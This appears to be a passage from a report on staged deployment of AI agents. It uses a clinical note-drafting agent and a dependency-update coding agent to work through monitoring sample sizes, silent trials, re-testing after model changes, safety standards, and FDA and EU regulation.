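Suppose the clinical drafting agent makes serious errors in 10% of notes instead of the expected 2%, and clinicians catch 80% of them. About 270 more errors a month than expected would get through if all 50 clinicians used the agent, compared with about 27 if only five did.

To notice the problem, the group could have clinicians check 80 random drafts a month, at a cost of $1,200, and suspend the agent if five or more contain a serious error. This would catch the bad agent within a month about 90% of the time, and would suspend an agent with the expected 2% error rate in about one month in 40. Detection takes equally long whether five clinicians use the agent or 50, because it depends on how many drafts people check, but with 50 users the agent writes more notes and so does more harm before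 it is caught. A team should therefore start with a few users, check a large share of the work, and widen the release as the results come in.

### What each stage can measure

| Stage | What it adds | What it risks | Result that allows the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Results on chosen cases, including ones too dangerous to try live | Little, if the test machine is sealed off | Few enough failures, and safeguards that stop planted errors |
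| Silent trial | The real mix of work | Leaks of private data, and delay | No large rise in failures, and no new kind of severe failure |
| Limited release with review | How well people check the agent, and what its actions lead to | Errors that reviewers miss | Fewer uncaught errors than people make without the agent |
| Wider use with monitoring | Uncommon failures, and changes over time | Errors that spread before anyone notices | Failures stay under a limit set beforehand |

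Offline tests are often tidier than real work. Shah and colleagues asked clinicians to guess which of Hyperscribe's test cases came from real visits and which from a language model. The clinicians recognised 86% of the model-written cases. Speakers in real visits interrupted each other and jumped between subjects, while speakers in the model's transcripts took orderly turns. An agent that copes with orderly conversations might do worse in a real clinic, and a silent trial would show this before anyone relied on its drafts.

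In a silent trial, the dependency-update agent would work on a copy of the code while engineers made the same updates themselves. The engineers' versions would serve as reference answers, so nobody would have to build test tasks. But the trial couldn't show what happens after an update reaches customers.

In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, the Princeton researchers recommend setting thresholds for all four dimensions of reliability before an agent goes into production. They would set higher thresholds for a chatbot that handles payments than for an internal research assistant, but they give no numbers. A team can derive its own thresholds from the failure rate at which the agent is no longer worth using.

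### A schedule for each deployment

Suppose again that the dependency-update agent makes 5,000 updates a year, each update saves $20, each failure costs $2,000, and the failure rate is either 0.5% or 3%. An engineer who costs $100 an hour takes five minutes to review an update.

| Stage | Evidence | Cost | Continue if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | 100 past updates, and 299 planted commands to delete data | $5,000, plus a little computing | At most two updates fail, and the safeguard blocks every command |
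| Silent trial, 4 weeks | About 385 current updates | $4,000 | At most five fail |
| Limited release, 10 weeks | About 960 updates, each approved by an engineer | $8,000 | At most nine fail, including those the engineers catch |
| Unattended merges | All updates except major versions and database software, which still need approval | Monitoring and repairs | Fewer than six fail in any four weeks |

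The value-of-information calculation gave 200 tests as the best number at this volume, but only for owners choosing between unattended release and no release. With other checks to follow, 100 tests are enough. A bad agent would pass them 42% of the time, but the silent trial would then catch it 97% of the time, provided the comparison with the engineers' versions reveals the failures. Each result from the silent trial costs about $10 instead of $50.

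For the clinical drafting agent, checking a draft costs $15, as before.

| Stage | Evidence | Cost of checking | Continue if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Drafts from 200 recorded visits | $3,000 | At most 10 contain a serious error |
| Silent trial, 4 weeks | 400 hidden drafts, checked by the clinicians who saw the patients | $6,000 | At most 14 contain a serious error |
| Limited release, 3 months | Five clinicians, 100 planted errors and 80 checked drafts a month | $3,600, plus planting the errors | Clinicians catch at least 80 of the planted errors |
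| Wider use | 25 clinicians, then all 50, still signing every draft | $14,400 a year | Fewer than five of each month's 80 drafts contain a serious error |

An agent with a 2% error rate would pass the offline tests more than 99% of the time, and one with a 10% rate less than 1% of the time.

Uncaught errors are too rare to count in a small release, so the group estimates them from the agent's error rate and the share of errors that clinicians catch. If the group found eight serious errors in 400 drafts, and clinicians caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the estimated share of signed notes with a serious error would be 0.4%. At the worst ends of both confidence intervals, it would be about 1.1%, close to the 1% assumed earlier for clinicians working without the agent.

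The monthly check is good at detecting a large rise in the agent's error rate but often misses a small one. If the rate doubled to 4%, the alarm would go off in only about one month in five. The group should also track signals that cover every note, such as the number of orders that clinicians cancel within a few days. These signals are less accurate than an expert's reading, but a sudden rise would be a reason to check more drafts.

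### Hyperscribe's first months in use

Live use can reveal errors, as clinicians' comments on Hyperscribe show. Shah and colleagues report that clinicians left 107 comments in the software between September and December 2025. The share of comments reporting an error fell from 79% in September to 30% in December, while the share that were positive rose from 14% to 45%.

Some comments described problems that the rubrics couldn't detect, because a rubric scores only a finished note. For example, one clinician couldn't stop a recording after pausing it, and the team redesigned the controls. The most common complaint, in 42 comments, was that the agent failed to produce proper chart entries, for example by reducing a treatment plan to one sentence.

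Eight comments were about statements attributed to the wrong person, including the father's psychiatric history recorded as the patient's own. The team found that one of its prompts was vague about who was speaking, so it rewrote the prompt. It also changed its speech-to-text provider. Only two such comments arrived afterward, but the comments aren't enough to tell which change helped.

The fall from 79% to 30% doesn't mean that the agent's error rate fell by more than half. If clinicians reported 30 errors and made eight other comments in September, then reported 30 errors and made 70 other comments in December, the share of error reports would fall from 79% to 30% with no change in the number of errors reported. Calculating an error rate would require dividing the number of errors by the number of notes written, which the study doesn't do. Pan and colleagues describe this as a common problem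 with AI incident reports, which rarely record how much work the system did.

The monthly samples may also have been very small. The published percentages fit 11 error reports among 14 comments in September and six among 20 in December, although larger numbers would fit too. The comments came from early adopters, who may be unusually keen to give feedback, and clinicians can report only the errors they notice.

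Comments are still useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test. The study lists one patient's data contaminating another's, with no clear cause, as an example of an issue that needs longer research. A single report like that matters more than a dozen about long-winded notes, but it could go unnoticed if the share of error reports is falling.

### Re-testing after a change

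Before releasing any change to Hyperscribe, the team scores the new version on the whole test suite. These scores can also help the team judge whether a cheaper design is good enough. The team estimates that moving simpler steps to smaller models cut costs by 20–30%, and the median score stayed at about 95%. But new rare errors might not change the median, so a team should also read the lowest-scoring notes.

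Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to an agent's prompts, model, tools or workflow and re-testing the parts it affects. How much to repeat depends on the change:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New wording in a prompt | The test suite, with a task-by-task comparison of the two versions |
| New model | The test suite, a silent trial and a short period of full review |
| New tool or permission | The permission check, the safeguard tests and tasks that use the tool |
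| New record system or issue tracker | The test suite on the new system, then a silent trial |

Some changes happen without the team's knowledge, such as when a provider switches models under the same name. A team can check for such changes by rerunning a small, fixed set of tasks every week. An agent that stores lessons from past work can also change itself, and Pan and colleagues would treat each change it keeps as a new version to test.

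Frequent model changes also limit what can be concluded from a period without severe failures. If the dependency-update agent gets a new model every three months, it makes only about 1,250 updates with each one. Even if none fails severely, the rule of three supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.24%, or 12 severe failures a year. Evidence about a separate safeguard stays useful for longer because the safeguard doesn't change with the model. But a new model might try commands that the old one never used, so the owners should still repeat the safeguard tests.

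### How safety standards match evidence to risk

Three standards show different ways to demand more evidence where a failure would do more harm.

| Standard | What sets the level | What a higher level demands |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (industrial safety systems) | How far a protective function has to reduce a risk | A lower failure rate and stricter development |
| DO-178C (aircraft software) | The worst effect that a software failure could have on the aircraft | More engineering objectives, from none at level E to 71 at level A |
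| ISO 14971 (medical devices) | The probability and severity of each possible harm | The standard has no fixed levels, and makers set their own limits for acceptable risk |

IEC 61508 sets four safety integrity levels for protective functions, not for the whole plant. If a function rarely has to act, level 1 allows it to fail between once in 10 and once in 100 times when needed, and level 4 between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. For the dependency-update agent, the equivalent function is the safeguard that blocks deletions. Blocking all 299 planted commands would show a failure rate below 1%, roughly the numerical target for level 2, but the standard would also require evidence about how engineers designed and checked the safeguard.

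Aviation deals differently with software whose failure rate is too low to measure. The DO-178C standard requires evidence about the development process, such as tests traced to every requirement, rather than a set failure rate for the software. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must check more of the work. According to the Princeton researchers, an agent would struggle to meet the standard because it requires deterministic behaviour.

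ISO 14971 gives device makers the most discretion. They list the ways a device could cause harm, estimate each risk and reduce those they consider too high, preferably by changing the design before relying on warnings. They must also keep collecting information after the device goes on sale and revise their estimates.

In March 2026 the Princeton researchers asked NIST to write guidance that matches reliability requirements to types of agent deployment, much as integrity levels reflect the severity of harm. In the meantime, a team can set levels for individual actions. The medical group might require little evidence before the agent drafts a visit summary, more before it drafts a prescription, and the most before any order takes effect without a signature.

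### What the law requires in medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
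- It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
- It shows the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

The non-binding guidance sets out how the FDA reads the law. Software that gives one specific recommendation fails the third criterion, but the FDA says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Software that advises patients counts as a device. So does software for urgent decisions, because a rushed professional has no time to check its reasoning.

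If the clinical drafting agent suggests treatments and a clinician reviews them, it could qualify as non-device software. It probably wouldn't qualify if its orders took effect without a signature, because it would then replace the clinician's judgement. Adding an alert for emergencies during a visit might also make it a device, even though the alert could prevent some of the worst omissions.

A change to a device can require a new FDA submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Under a law passed in 2022, makers can instead get approval for planned changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) advises makers to describe each planned change, how they will develop and test it, and its likely effects. Healthcare Dive adds that the changes must be specific and testable, and stay within the device's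 intended use. This may be difficult for a maker that buys its model from another company, because it can't describe that company's future models in detail.

Rules for generative AI are still at an early stage. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper that covers risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The paper rates devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports this approach but wants it refined (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026).

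The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in listed sensitive areas and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the original deadlines for both groups, partly because technical standards and national oversight bodies were behind schedule. AI in medical devices remains subject to the 2028 deadline, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and existing EU medical device law applies in the meantime.

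### Why coding agents face fewer rules

An agent that maintains ordinary business software faces no comparable requirement. The FDA has no role, and software maintenance is not on the EU's list of sensitive areas. The National Law Review reports that the list covers uses such as hiring, education, credit and critical infrastructure. In July 2026, the EU also narrowed its definition of a safety component, which now excludes AI meant solely for purposes such as automation or convenience.

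Code in an aircraft or a medical device still has to meet that industry's requirements when an agent writes or changes it. A company may also be liable after something goes wrong. The Princeton researchers cite a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's answers. For most coding agents, though, the owners decide how much to test before release.

### Testing heavily or releasing narrowly

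Evidence from live use can be much cheaper than evidence from tests. If the chance that the dependency-update agent has the lower failure rate is again 70%, the expected harm is $25 per change. The table subtracts the $20 each change saves and adds about $8 where an engineer reviews the change.

| Source of one result | Average net cost |
|---|---|
| Offline test | $50 |
| Live change without review | $5 |
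| Live change with review that catches half of failures | $1 |
| Live change with review that catches 80% of failures | A gain of $7 |

On these figures, the owners should do only enough offline testing to rule out a very bad agent, then learn the rest from reviewed live changes. This works because failures do fairly little damage and engineers usually notice them soon. But a bug that stays hidden for three months, as Microsoft's did, would get into many more updates before anyone counted the first failure. The owners should also count losses to customers, who didn't agree to take part in an experiment.

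Even a small chance of disaster can make testing before release a cheaper source of evidence than limited use. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent corrupts customer data in one of every 1,000 changes, at a cost of $500,000 each time. That adds $150 to the expected harm of each unreviewed change, so a $50 test becomes the cheaper option. Heavy testing before release is the better use of money when one failure could be ruinous, when it happens too fast for anyone to stop, or when a realistic copy of the system is cheap to build, and all three can be true when an agent could delete a database.

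Releasing the clinical drafting agent doesn't make expert checks of its drafts any cheaper. But delaying release also does harm if, as assumed earlier, signed drafts contain fewer serious errors than clinicians' own notes. Once 200 offline drafts and a silent trial have shown that a 10% error rate is unlikely, releasing the agent to five clinicians is probably better than more offline testing.

Live use could also help the group collect the 600,000 notes it would need before it stopped requiring signatures. Clinicians already read every draft they sign, so if the software recorded their corrections, the group could collect that many in three years at little extra cost. If clinicians catch only 80% of severe errors, the group would need 750,000 notes in which they found none, which would take almost four years. The agent would have to keep the same model throughout.
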